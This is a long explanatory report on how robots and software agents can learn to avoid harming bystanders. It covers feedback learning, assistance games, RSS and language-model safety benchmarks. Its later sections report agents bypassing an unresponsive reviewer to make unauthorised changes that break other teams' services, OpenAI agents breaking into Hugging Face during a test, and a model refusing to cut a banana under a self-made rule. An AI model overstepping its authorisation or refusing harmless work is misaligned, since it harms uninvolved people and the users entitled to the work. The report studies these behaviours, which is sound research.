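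Corrections needed the least feedback. Random questions with exact penalties greatly reduced side effects after 500 answers, as did strict approval, in which the person rejected every harmful action. Strict approval was less useful when every route did some damage, because the robot could not tell mild harm from severe harm. Lenient approval, which rejected only severe harm, left the robot unaware of mild harm. More demonstrations did not always help, because the robot learned nothing about places the demonstrator had not visited.

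Random questions cover most of the grid, while a robot that explores for itself gets feedback mainly about the area around its usual route. That was often enough in the tests, but it might not be enough for a delivery robot diverted by roadworks onto an unfamiliar street.

These tests simulated the person, who answered immediately and accurately. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, let the robot choose where to ask and what kind of feedback to ask for. Its score for each kind is roughly

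chance of an answer ÷ (remaining error × effort for the person) + a bonus for kinds it has rarely used

The remaining error is the mismatch between the feedback and what the robot has learned from it. In four simulated worlds, this way of choosing which kind of feedback to ask for did as well as or better than others, such as always asking for the easiest kind. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in one world and after them in another.

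Anand and Saisubramanian say that the robot avoided side effects without doing much worse at its task. But in a room full of vases, its average cost was 63, compared with 54 for a robot that knew all the penalties from the start and 36 for one that ignored the vases. A company that sells fast deliveries would probably be reluctant to accept a 75% increase over the robot that ignored the vases. Anand and Saisubramanian have not yet tested the method with real users.

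No amount of feedback will teach a robot when to be careful if its description of the world leaves out whatever caused the harm, or the person complaining about it. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed puddles and pedestrians from the car's description, leaving only its speed, it learned much less well. Suppose a route of 20 squares has puddles on 3 of them, and the slack lets the car slow down 3 times. A car that registers puddles slows down for all of them. A car that registers only its speed has no basis for choosing those squares, and if it chose at random, it would slow down for any given puddle 15% of the time.

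In that case, people can change the surroundings instead. In another version of the box-pushing test, a simulated helper watched up to five of the robot's runs and then chose a change that prevented the damage, such as covering the rug, so the robot did not have to learn anything. Another possible change was blocking access to the area around the rug, which in a real building might also keep people out.

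### A game in which only the human knows the goal

The feedback method gives the robot a fixed task and adds what people dislike. In an *assistance game*, the robot is uncertain about the whole objective. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined this as a game between a human and a robot with the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. It learns about θ by watching what the human does, without copying her desires. If it sees that she wants coffee, it learns to fetch coffee for her, not to want coffee itself.

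When a human and a robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach. In one example, she makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she makes two staples, worth 1.02, the robot infers that she strongly prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gains 4.1 from the robot's work by giving up 0.02 in her own. In simulations with 500 random sets of preferences, demonstrations designed to teach worked better than demonstrations that just did the task as well as possible.

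Uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, note that an agent designed to estimate its reward may value human input because it improves the estimate. For example, a cart may have reason to ask before crossing a ward at night if it sees an 80% chance that crossing is harmless and earns 10 points, and a 20% chance that it wakes the patients and loses 20.

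| What the cart does | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Stays out | 0 |
| Crosses without asking | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Asks, and crosses only if told it may | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |

Asking is worth 4 points, so the cart should ask unless the interruption would lose more points than that. Asking would be worth only 0.2 points if the cart were 99% sure, and nothing if it were certain. A cart with a fixed objective is always certain in this sense, even when the objective is wrong.

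This protection depends on having the right person to ask. If nobody is available, the cart crosses, because 4 is more than 0, and it has a one-in-five chance of waking the ward. If it asks a nurse who is waiting for the linen and doesn't mind the noise, she may always say yes, and the patients are then no better off than if the cart hadn't asked, even though it deferred to a human as designed.

Assistance games are hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that they reduce to a simpler kind of problem with a single decision-maker, but this decision-maker has to choose a plan that gives the human an action for each possible θ. With 5 actions and 10 possible values of θ, there are 5^10 such plans, or nearly 10 million, at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that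 the human already knows θ to cut the complexity by an exponential factor. In the example, its method finds the human's best action for each θ separately, which takes about 50 comparisons for each robot action. The method also works when the human isn't perfectly rational.

### More than one human

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* begins with the claim that a machine should align its values with those of "the humans in its environment", but its formal game includes only one human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a possible extension to a group of people with competing aims, in which the robot would try to maximise the group's collective utility.

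The simplest version would give each person her own θ and add up everyone's rewards, perhaps with weights. This makes the calculation much larger, because if each of six people has 10 possible values of θ, there are a million combinations. The shortcut that Malik and colleagues found would not apply directly, because it relies on a human who knows everything relevant about the reward, and each person in a group knows only her own preferences.

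People in a group may also have a reason to mislead the robot. Suppose a delivery now would save the kitchen 4 minutes but delay a porter by 3. A robot that minimizes the total time lost would make the delivery. If the porter claims that it would delay him by 5 minutes, the robot waits, and the kitchen loses 4 minutes to save him 3. In the game with one human, the human would gain nothing by misleading the robot, because they both have the same reward.

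Even honest answers would not settle how to combine people's preferences. Suppose nurses, porters and patients rank three delivery times, and each group has one vote.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | Morning | Noon | Evening |
| Porters | Noon | Evening | Morning |
| Patients | Evening | Morning | Noon |

Two of the three groups prefer morning to noon, two prefer noon to evening, and two prefer evening to morning. Whichever time the robot chooses, a majority would prefer another. Knowing how strongly each group feels would help, but someone would still have to decide how to compare a nurse's annoyance with a patient's. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a long line of economic research to argue that individual preferences alone cannot produce a coherent measure of social welfare. Any such measure requires a collective judgment about which values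 to pursue, so some people's values will inevitably lose out.

They also point out that even a perfect market gives more weight to people who start with more. Something similar could happen with robots. A company that learns mainly from its customers gives them most of the weight, and a pedestrian who has bought nothing gets little or none, even though nobody decided she should count for less.

### What a worker knows without being told

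Human employers also leave some of their wishes unstated, yet workers who carry boxes rarely break vases. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, who works in law and economics, use this comparison to explain what the robot lacks. Contracts are nearly always incomplete because the parties cannot foresee everything, writing it all down is expensive, and courts cannot check some of what matters. They argue that an agent's reward is incomplete for much the same reasons, and that errors in it are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

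Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she moves across a room and does not mention vases. If a vase is in her way, she walks around it, because law and custom add an implied term that she should not damage things. She knows that if she broke the vase, her employer could charge her for it or fire her, other people could criticise her, and she might feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no equivalent of the implied term or these penalties.

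A list of norms would not be enough for the robot, because the right answer depends on the situation. Breaking the vase may be fine if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, but it may not be if the patients believe that the vase is sacred and that breaking it would hurt their chances of recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want robots that can work out what the surrounding community's rules imply, as the worker does. One possible source is text, from which language models have already learned a lot about what people object to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer this as a conjecture, and the comparison with contracts explains the problem better than it shows how to solve it.

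An easier lesson to apply comes from contract economics. When an employer can measure only part of a job, strong rewards for that part draw effort away from the rest, so weaker rewards may work better. For example, schools that pay teachers by test scores encourage them to teach to the test. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a driverless car may need a weaker reward for speed than designers could give it, because courtesy to other drivers is much harder to reward. The same reasoning applies to the pick rate in Amazon's warehouses, which is much easier to measure than the strain on workers.

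The vase example leaves out bystanders, since the vase presumably belongs to whoever is paying for the work. A stranger in the corridor has no contract with anyone there, but the worker still wouldn't barge into him, because law and manners protect him too. These protections depend partly on the stranger being able to complain or sue, and on the worker caring if he does. A robot doesn't fear being fired, so complaints and lawsuits have to put pressure on the company that trains it.

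### Who objects on behalf of a stranger?

Saisubramanian and colleagues treat the penalty for a side effect as depending on the user's tolerance. This is reasonable when the side effect is on the user's own rug, but when a car splashes a pedestrian, it means the user in the car decides how bad it is for someone else to be soaked. The user can also override the slack if it seems too large, and so decides how much slower the car may go to avoid splashing people.

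A robot could ask the pedestrian instead, but she may be gone before it can. The formula for choosing a kind of feedback includes the chance of getting an answer, which is close to zero for every kind when someone passes only once. She also has little reason to teach the robot. A passer-by who corrects a delivery robot mostly helps whoever meets it next, whereas the human in the office-supplies game gives up a little now because the robot will work for her afterwards.

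A bystander's silence can also mislead a robot that learns from corrections, because the robot treats any action that nobody interrupts as acceptable. Suppose it blocks 500 people in the same way, the right penalty is 10 each time, and one person complains. If the robot gives the other 499 encounters a penalty of zero, the average penalty in its data is 10 ÷ 500 = 0.02. More encounters would make it more confident in the wrong number. A company could avoid this by treating silence as missing data, but it would then have very little data.

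At the invented rate of 11 complaints a year in the earlier Santa Monica example, it would take about 45 years to collect 500, the number of answers that strict approval used in the grid tests. This somewhat overstates the difficulty, because some of those 500 answers were approvals of harmless actions, and a robot learns more from a complaint than from such an approval. Even so, a company that wants to learn what strangers object to will have to seek them out, for example by paying wheelchair users to test its routes or interviewing people on the pavement.

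Robots could also learn from reactions that people do not mean as feedback. Anand and Saisubramanian include gaze as one such reaction and cite work on facial expressions and gestures. A pedestrian who frowns and steps off the kerb gives the robot useful information without stopping. However, the robot needs to see her do it, and many people would object to a delivery company recording their faces.

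Bystanders can report harm without knowing who owns the robot. Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects* describes a public repository of cases from deployed systems, with the date, place and circumstances of each. Saisubramanian and colleagues invite reports based on personal experience, published papers or news stories, and check each one before adding it. The repository is mainly for researchers, so a report is more likely to improve a later design than to change the behavior of the robot that was reported.

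### Before anyone has complained

A designer can get some feedback before the robot does any harm, by asking people to approve or reject actions it has not yet taken or by letting it explore in a simulator. But somebody has to think of the harm first. For example, a simulator penalises splashing only if its designers included puddles, pedestrians and people's dislike of getting wet.

Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a more cautious method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh. The robot starts by locking every feature of its surroundings that it isn't sure people would let it change. If it can do its task without changing a locked feature, it goes ahead. Otherwise, it asks which ones it may change. In a later version, the robot stops work if it cannot avoid a side effect. This method would protect the first vase as well as the second, but a robot on a busy street might spend most of its time asking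 or waiting. The method also needs a list of features, and it can't take care to keep a pedestrian dry unless "the pedestrian is dry" is on that list.

Another method, by Shah and colleagues, infers people's preferences from how they have already arranged a place. If a vase is still standing in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it, so a robot should too. The robot must know enough about how the room works to tell whether people took care to avoid the vase or it survived by chance. A vase on a high shelf, for example, may have survived because nobody could reach it.

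Inferring what people want from their surroundings is promising for bystanders because they don't need to be present. A kerb ramp shows that somebody wanted wheelchair users to be able to cross there, even if none is in sight. But a robot that learns this way also learns from a place's flaws. On a street with no ramps, it would find no sign that anyone needs one, and might conclude that it can park on the pavement.

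## Do language models know enough about people to solve the problem?

A *language model*, a program trained on vast amounts of human writing, has more information about what people need than a robot that learns this only from the street where it works. People have written about ramps, wet floors, hot coffee and small children, so a robot that runs on such a model may already have the information that it should not roll over a foot or block a wheelchair.

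Language models might spare designers from having to list everything an agent must take into account. Most of the methods so far need a list of features, bystanders' value functions or complaints. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call everyday safety limits "hard to exhaustively enumerate". A soft toy must not go on a hot stove, a wine glass has to stay upright, and nobody should serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. A model that has learned thousands of such limits from text could fill gaps in a designer's instructions, as a worker's common sense fills gaps in an incomplete contract.

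Knowing a norm protects a bystander only if the machine recognises that the norm applies and gives it enough weight against the task. A driver who knows she must not park across a kerb ramp may still do it because snow has covered the ramp, or because she is late and decides her errand matters more. Repeating the rule would not help much in either case.

### Judging a described scene

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a set of tests called ASIMOV. One part uses injury reports from the emergency departments of about 100 American hospitals. A language model turns each report into a short scene with possible actions, and the model under test classifies which actions are undesirable. In one scene, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway and the pupils are about to change classes. The custodian can put out "Wet Floor" signs or leave without doing so.

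Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people about 90% of the time on the injury scenes, where guessing would score about 50%. Across all of ASIMOV, which also includes altered photographs and ethical dilemmas, Gemini scored 83.6%. Adding a short list of rules before the question raised Gemini's score on the injury scenes to 94.7%, which halved its errors.

Gemini had generated those rules itself from pictures of undesirable situations, so they presumably served more as a reminder than as new knowledge. Part of the gain may also come from the wording, because Sermanet and colleagues asked whether an action broke the rules, which is clearer than asking whether it was undesirable. They still want robots to have written rules, since people can read and change them, and since the small, fast models that suit robots may have less knowledge. But rules can also lead to mistakes. In a live demonstration,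 the model rejected cutting a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a harder version of the ASIMOV benchmark, and tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and some smaller models on it.

| What the model had to do | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury | Text | 92.3% right (average of the three large models) |
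| Say whether the risk is highly severe | Text | 88.7% right (same average) |
| Say how an action would change the risk | Text | 74% right (best models) |
| Say how severe the injury would be after the action | Text | 66% right (best models) |
| Find the last moment to prevent an injury | Video | Within half a second in 56% of videos (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Point only to objects within the robot's stated limits | Images | Broke a limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

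The models were much better at recognising a danger than at predicting how an action would affect it, which a robot has to do whenever it chooses a move. They also recognised risks less accurately on video than on text, with accuracy 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1, 40% lower for GPT-5 and only modestly lower for Gemini. Gemini's estimate of the last safe moment was off by up to 0.75 seconds on average, enough time for a delivery robot at 5 mph to travel about 1.7 metres.

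The results for stated limits help to distinguish not knowing a rule from failing to apply it. The instructions told the model, for example, that it could not lift anything over 20 kg, so it only had to identify which objects the rule excluded. Every model got this wrong in more than a third of cases. Many of these limits concern grippers and weights, so the failures are partly about physics, but a dropped box can still injure someone. All the models improved when they had more computing time to reason, which a robot moving among people may not have.

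A model's knowledge may also cover some people better than others, because the writing it learns manners from also contains people's prejudices. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) tested language models for discrimination in choices a robot might face, such as how close to come to someone, what facial expression to show, and how to act in a rescue or when helping at home. They also tested whether the models could identify what was safe in context. An earlier study led by Hundt had found that a robotics program identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of other people. If software fails to identify someone as human, it does not represent them as a person, and its knowledge of how to treat people will not protect them.

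These tests examine what a language model chooses or says, and most of them hint that something could be wrong. Asking a model whether an action is undesirable gives it a reason to look for danger, but telling a robot to put a cup on a coaster does not. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) argues on similar grounds that safety is a property of the decisions a robot makes while acting, rather than of its answers about hazards.

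Google DeepMind's latest test, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether a model that directs a robot refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain, according to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. Her announcement contains no scores, even for the company's own model.

### Acting in one

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests language models that control a robot arm, using a set of tasks called RoboRisk, with 92 in simulation and 13 on a real arm. Some instructions are harmful in themselves, such as putting a phone in water. Others are harmless, but the obvious way to follow them would cause harm, such as moving a cup to a coaster when a laptop lies between them. In another task, the arm is lifting a dumbbell into a laundry basket when a cat jumps in.

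The table shows how often six current models did harm, with and without LEASH, a safety system the researchers also designed. Each figure from simulation covers 276 runs.

| Model | Simulation | Simulation with LEASH | Real arm | Real arm with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9% | 6% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18% | 1% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
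| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61% | 13% | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Zhu and colleagues chose dangerous tasks, so these rates do not show how often the models would do harm in an ordinary kitchen. They also counted potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, and much of the damage was to objects. A model that did no harm in its 13 runs on the real robot arm could still have a true harm rate of about 20%.

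Most of the models rarely forgot what a person had told them, although Claude Opus 5.5 did put a pear on a plate after the user had mentioned a pear allergy. They did worst when the instruction was harmless but carrying it out could create a danger. GPT-6 Astra, for example, carried a cup of milk straight over a power strip. A model this capable very likely has the information that spilling milk on a power strip is dangerous. Zhu and colleagues conclude that these models rarely plan for safety unless an explicit policy requires it.

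LEASH provides such a policy. The controlling model reads a list of safety rules, and a second model checks the task, each action and any step that may be irreversible, such as opening the gripper. In one version, GPT-6 Luna did the checking while GPT-6 Astra controlled the arm, and there was no harm in 276 simulated runs. When Luna controlled the arm without the rules, it caused harm in 61% of runs. The comparison is imperfect because Astra also had the rules and some of Luna's harm came from clumsy movement. Still, it suggests that a model can propose the same kind of action that it would recognise as bad if asked to check.

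Each check with Luna took about 20 seconds, and a task needed at least ten checks, which adds more than three minutes to a job that took Astra about four. A faster model that only gives scores did the same checks and added less than 2% to the time Astra and Sol took.

The models became much more cautious when the arm was real and a person was near it. One task was to move a cleaver around somebody's hand, and another was to give a person a small knife. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 never completed either task safely on the real arm, and in many runs they didn't begin the movement. In similar simulated scenes, Astra and Sol rarely declined.

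This also changes how to read the zeros in the last column. With LEASH, each of the four models safely completed 11 of the 13 tasks, all except the two with a blade near a person. The system prevented harm in those two because the models left them undone, which is sensible when a cleaver is involved. But Parada also describes Google's new model's ability to bring a robot to a safe stop when somebody comes too close as an advance, and the Danish hospital's robots already did that, which annoyed the porters behind them.

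### Favours at somebody else's expense

Software agents can harm bystanders too, such as a team whose service stops working because of a change somewhere else. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) studied this in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, using pairs of agents that write code in the same collection of files. Each agent has its own tasks and owns some of the files. One agent, the requester, needs changes to files that belong to the other, the owner. The requester is supposed to send these changes to a reviewer, which approves only those that harm nobody else. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer stops responding.

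The owner can still edit its own files, but nobody tells it to help and it earns no points for helping. If it makes the requester's change anyway, without review, the researchers call this a *favour*.

Other teams' services depend on the same files, but those teams aren't in the conversation. In half of the ten remaining tasks, the obvious change breaks one of their services, although a safe alternative exists. In one of these *trap tasks*, the requester needs a page size of 1,000, but the shared limit is 100. The owner can raise the shared limit, which affects every other service that uses it, or add a separate limit for the requester.

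The owners did favours in 47% of tasks, and 43.7% of the favours on trap tasks harmed an absent team. Models differed greatly.

| Model | Tasks with a favour | Trap favours that did harm, after a harmless warm-up | Trap favours that did harm, after a warm-up with rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 67–70% | 49.7% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42–60% | 70.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 34–43% | 75.2% | 42.5% |
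| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29% | 0% | 1.4% |

The last two columns differ only in the warm-up, where the reviewer either saw two harmless changes or saw two harmful ones and rejected them. Rejecting the harmful changes sharply reduced the harm for three of the models, even though the later tasks were different. These models could evidently find a safe change, but often didn't look for one until something had drawn attention to the other teams. Claude looked for one without the reminder. It also did fewer favours here, but it is not reluctant to help in general, since it did favours in 89% of tasks in tests based on real open-source projects. Those tests had no absent team, so they do not show whether the favours would have harmed one.

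The agents had little sign that a change was harmful, because the tests they could run still passed afterward. Similarly, the hospital cart's log of journey times would look normal after a patient fell.

### What a penalty and feedback changed

Choudhury and colleagues then tried to reduce the harm, using only GPT-6 Luna and only trap tasks. In one condition, they used the simplest form of impact penalty: both agents lost 10 points for every test that failed in an absent team's service, the same number they earned for passing a test of their own. The penalty cut the share of favours that were harmful from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of tasks that included a favour also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

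In two other conditions, the agents lost no points but received an automatic report before the next task. The basic report showed which of the other teams' tests had failed and which agent had changed which files. A more detailed report traced each failure to the item responsible. The table converts the published rates into numbers of favours over 200 tasks.

| Condition | Favours | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful share |
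|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or report | 155 | 68 | 87 | 43.9% |
| Penalty | 141 | 34 | 107 | 24.1% |
| Basic report | 165 | 42 | 123 | 25.5% |
| Detailed report | 174 | 36 | 138 | 20.7% |

The penalty and the detailed report were about equally good for the absent teams, with 34 and 36 harmful favours respectively. The requesters did much better with the report, because the owners helped them more often. The penalty sometimes made an owner refuse or leave a change alone, and at least one of those changes had been safe.

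The experiment does not quite show that the agents cared about the other teams all along and only lacked information, because the reports came with an instruction to take into account failures affecting other teams. The penalty condition also combined information with a motive to act on it, since the agents saw a running record of the points they had lost.

The harm that remained under the penalty is easier to interpret, because an owner gained nothing from a favour and lost points if it broke another team's service. An agent that foresaw the damage and wanted only points would never have done a harmful favour, yet there were 34. A larger penalty would probably not have prevented most of them, because it cannot deter an agent that does not foresee the harm. Together with the robot tests, this makes noticing the weakest of the three abilities. Reports help with it, but only after somebody's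 service has broken. They are therefore less useful for harm that cannot be reversed the way a file can be restored, such as an injured foot.

### How much weight do the norms get?

There is less evidence on weight, and it is more mixed. When the reviewer was available throughout, GPT-6 Luna's agents did no favours, and requesters passed 93% of their tests. The agents bypassed the review only when it kept them from finishing a task.

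But the original instructions did not plainly forbid an owner from editing its own file for someone else. When the researchers added a rule against changes that an agent's own task did not need, favours fell to zero, even though the requesters then could not finish their work. A rule telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer was less effective. The requesters obeyed it, but owners who saw the requests in the shared channel carried them out anyway, and the harmful share stayed at about 44%. These agents followed explicit rules closely, but only as they were worded.

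A more worrying, real incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was not part of the test. Choudhury and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of the incident as an example of the unforeseen harm that agents can do when they interact, and note that the agents had coordinated without authorisation.

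Hugging Face was a bystander in this report's sense, and no person had chosen it as a victim. But the agents' task was to hack, so the case is weak evidence about an agent that books appointments or delivers linen. It is also unclear whether the agents treated the company as a legitimate part of the exercise. If they did, they failed to notice that an ordinary norm applied. If they recognised an outsider and broke in anyway, they put the task ahead of the norm, and more knowledge about people would not have helped.

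A cleaner test would tell an agent exactly whom its plan will hurt and then vary the reward for going ahead. Researchers could adapt Choudhury and colleagues' set-up by naming the service that a change will break and awarding the owner 0, 10 or 100 points for the change. If the harmful share stayed near zero at every reward level, the agents would be treating the absent team's interests almost as a hard constraint. If it rose with the reward, researchers could estimate how much a stranger's loss counts, as they can from the weight at which the hospital cart changes its route.

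## Should people enter a design through its purpose, its constraints or its operating rules?

Software may detect that a delivery robot is about to block a wheelchair, but somebody still has to decide what the robot should do. Suppose a company builds a robot 60 cm wide to carry restaurant meals along city pavements, and at first its only goal is to deliver quickly. The company could account for other people in three ways. It could change the purpose to "deliver without making the pavement worse for others", so that other people's lost time counts in the robot's objective. It could keep the goal and add hard constraints, such as never stopping on a kerb ramp. Or it could set operating rules that limit where, when and how fast the robot runs, and pay staff to help when it gets stuck.

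The quickest route takes 8 minutes and passes a bus stop where 12 people are queuing. The robot would delay each of them by 10 seconds, or 2 minutes in total. An empty back street takes 11 minutes. A robot that counts everyone's minutes equally scores the first route at 8 + 2 = 10 and the back street at 11, so it goes past the queue. If one of the 12 uses a wheelchair and would have to wait 3 minutes for the robot to get out of her way, the first route scores about 12.8, so the robot takes the back street.

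| Where people enter | Rule for the robot | What it protects | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Count the minutes other people lose | People's time, whatever causes the delay | A limit that no number of hungry customers can outweigh |
| Constraints | Leave 90 cm clear and keep off ramps | Wheelchair access, however late the meal | How bad it is to hold up 12 people for 10 seconds each |
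| Operating rules | Stay off the main street from noon to 2 p.m. | People at times and places known to be busy | Who is on the pavement now |

Operating rules need the least from the software, since a map and a clock are enough to keep a robot off a street at set hours. But they don't protect a crowd that gathers when the robot is allowed there, and human staff are an unreliable backup. The operator in the Tempe crash was watching television, and during San Francisco's blackout, Waymo's staff received more requests for help than they could answer promptly.

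### Conditions a robot may not disturb

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, showed how to build constraints into a planner, a program that works out a series of actions to reach a goal. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of their examples, a robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway.

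Their planner accepts two kinds of condition. If a *dont-disturb* condition holds at the start, every step of the plan must preserve it, even if the robot then fails to reach its goal. A *restore* condition only has to hold again at the end, and the goal takes priority over it. The delivery company might write:

dont-disturb(the ramp is clear or an attendant is present)

restore(the garden gate is closed)

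The robot may open the gate on its way to the door but should close the gate when it leaves, unless the customer has asked for it to stay open.

Before adding an action, the planner compares the action's effects with each condition. If unloading on the ramp would break the first condition, the planner has four possible repairs:

- *Disavow* the problem, if something is already blocking the ramp and the robot would change nothing.
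- *Confront* it, if the robot blocks the ramp only when its side hatch is open, by keeping the hatch shut.
- *Evade* it, by making the other half of the condition true, in this case by calling an attendant first.
- *Refuse* the action and look for somewhere else to unload.

Checking an action with 5 effects against conditions containing 20 terms takes only about 100 comparisons. Finding the best plan may mean examining every plan, so Weld and Etzioni preferred to accept any plan that reached the goal within the constraints.

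Dont-disturb conditions also never contradict one another, because they forbid only new violations and a robot that does nothing commits none. But this depends on the paper's assumption that only the robot causes change. On a real pavement, a robot might stop on a ramp because a bicycle is already blocking the ramp, and the conditions would not require it to move after the cyclist rides off. Standing still can also get in people's way, so a rule to stop for one person can conflict with a rule not to block another. Waymo's two rules about school buses conflicted in a similar way.

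The planner works out how to reach the goal before it considers restore conditions. If the robot can cross a newly sown lawn or use a path, it may choose the lawn and then find that it cannot remove its tracks. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged this flaw but had not encountered it in practice, because most actions in kitchens and computer files are easy to reverse. A robot that delays a pedestrian on a pavement cannot undo the delay.

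They also left open how to handle trade-offs. Their conditions are either true or false, so if the company forbade the robot to delay anyone for more than 10 seconds, it could still delay a thousand people for 10 seconds each.

### A safe distance between cars

Constraints can include quantities, as in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases RSS on four rules that most drivers would recognise. A car should keep a safe distance from the car in front, leave others room when it changes lanes, give way to avoid a crash even when it has priority, and take care where a person might be hidden from view. The aim is a car that never *causes* a crash, since no car can guarantee that nobody will drive into it.

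The formula for following another car assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. In slightly simplified notation, the minimum gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time, the rear car might still be accelerating at up to a. It then brakes at b_r or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_f.

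Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, about 34 mph. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during the half second it takes to respond, travelling 7.75 metres and reaching 16 m/s. It then brakes at 4 m/s² and needs another 16² / 8 = 32 metres to stop. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 15² / 16 = 14.1 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 7.75 + 32 − 14.1 = 25.7 metres.

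| What the designer assumes | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| The values above | 25.7 m |
| The front car can brake at 12 m/s² | 30.4 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 2 m/s² | 57.7 m |
| The rear car takes 2 seconds to respond | 65.1 m |

Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), if the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below a minimum, the car has to brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Otherwise, it can drive in any way that stays within its limits on acceleration and braking. This makes the rule easy to add to any driving software and possible to verify mathematically. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses RSS as a case study in that kind of verification.

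The formula also covers a danger that ordinary emergency braking systems miss. These systems typically brake when a collision is less than about 2 seconds away at current speeds. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) describes a car travelling at 10 m/s, 3 cm behind another travelling at 9.99 m/s. At those speeds the cars would collide in 3 seconds, so the system doesn't brake.

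But the guarantee depends on its assumptions. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the original formula can miss a collision that happens partway through braking. Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s, the front one brakes at 4 m/s², and the rear one brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second without accelerating. The formula gives a minimum gap of zero because the rear car needs less distance to stop. But the rear car would gain about a metre on the front car before their speeds matched. The original proof assumed that the rear car had the weaker brakes, and Koopman and his colleagues added a correction for when it has the stronger ones.

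A car also can't know how well the one in front brakes. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that a car would always have to keep the distance it would need behind a race car to rule out every crash. Designers instead assume a reasonable maximum for the front car's braking, b_f, which they can adjust to what a society expects. The hard constraint therefore still contains a trade-off between safety and convenience, which somebody made in advance by choosing b_f.

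*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that the proof also depends on other road users keeping to certain limits. At a crossing where a pedestrian has a red light, the car has priority, and RSS lets it assume that she will stay on the pavement, so it can approach at normal speed. It must brake if she steps out while it can still stop, but if she steps out later and it hits her, it is not responsible. A considerate driver who saw a child fidgeting at the kerb would slow down even with priority. The priority rule may be a fair way to assign blame, but it gives the car no reason to slow down for the child.

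A similar distance rule would keep the delivery robot from running into people but not from getting in their way, since it could park in front of a wheelchair and still be at a safe speed.

### Why start with the purpose?

Constraints protect people only from harms that somebody thought to rule out. A robot that leaves 90 cm clear and keeps off ramps might still block a bus door, because nobody wrote a rule about bus doors. If its objective counted other people's lost time, it would have a reason to move, provided it could predict the delay. The objective would cover causes of delay that its designers didn't foresee, but only because they foresaw delay itself as a harm. If the motor's whine frightened guide dogs, an objective that counted only lost time would probably not account for that either.

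A robot that maximises speed within a constraint will also tend to go up to the limit. If it must leave people at least 90 cm, it will tend to leave exactly 90 cm whenever that saves a second, even if 120 cm would let them pass much more comfortably. A considerate objective gives it a reason to leave the extra space.

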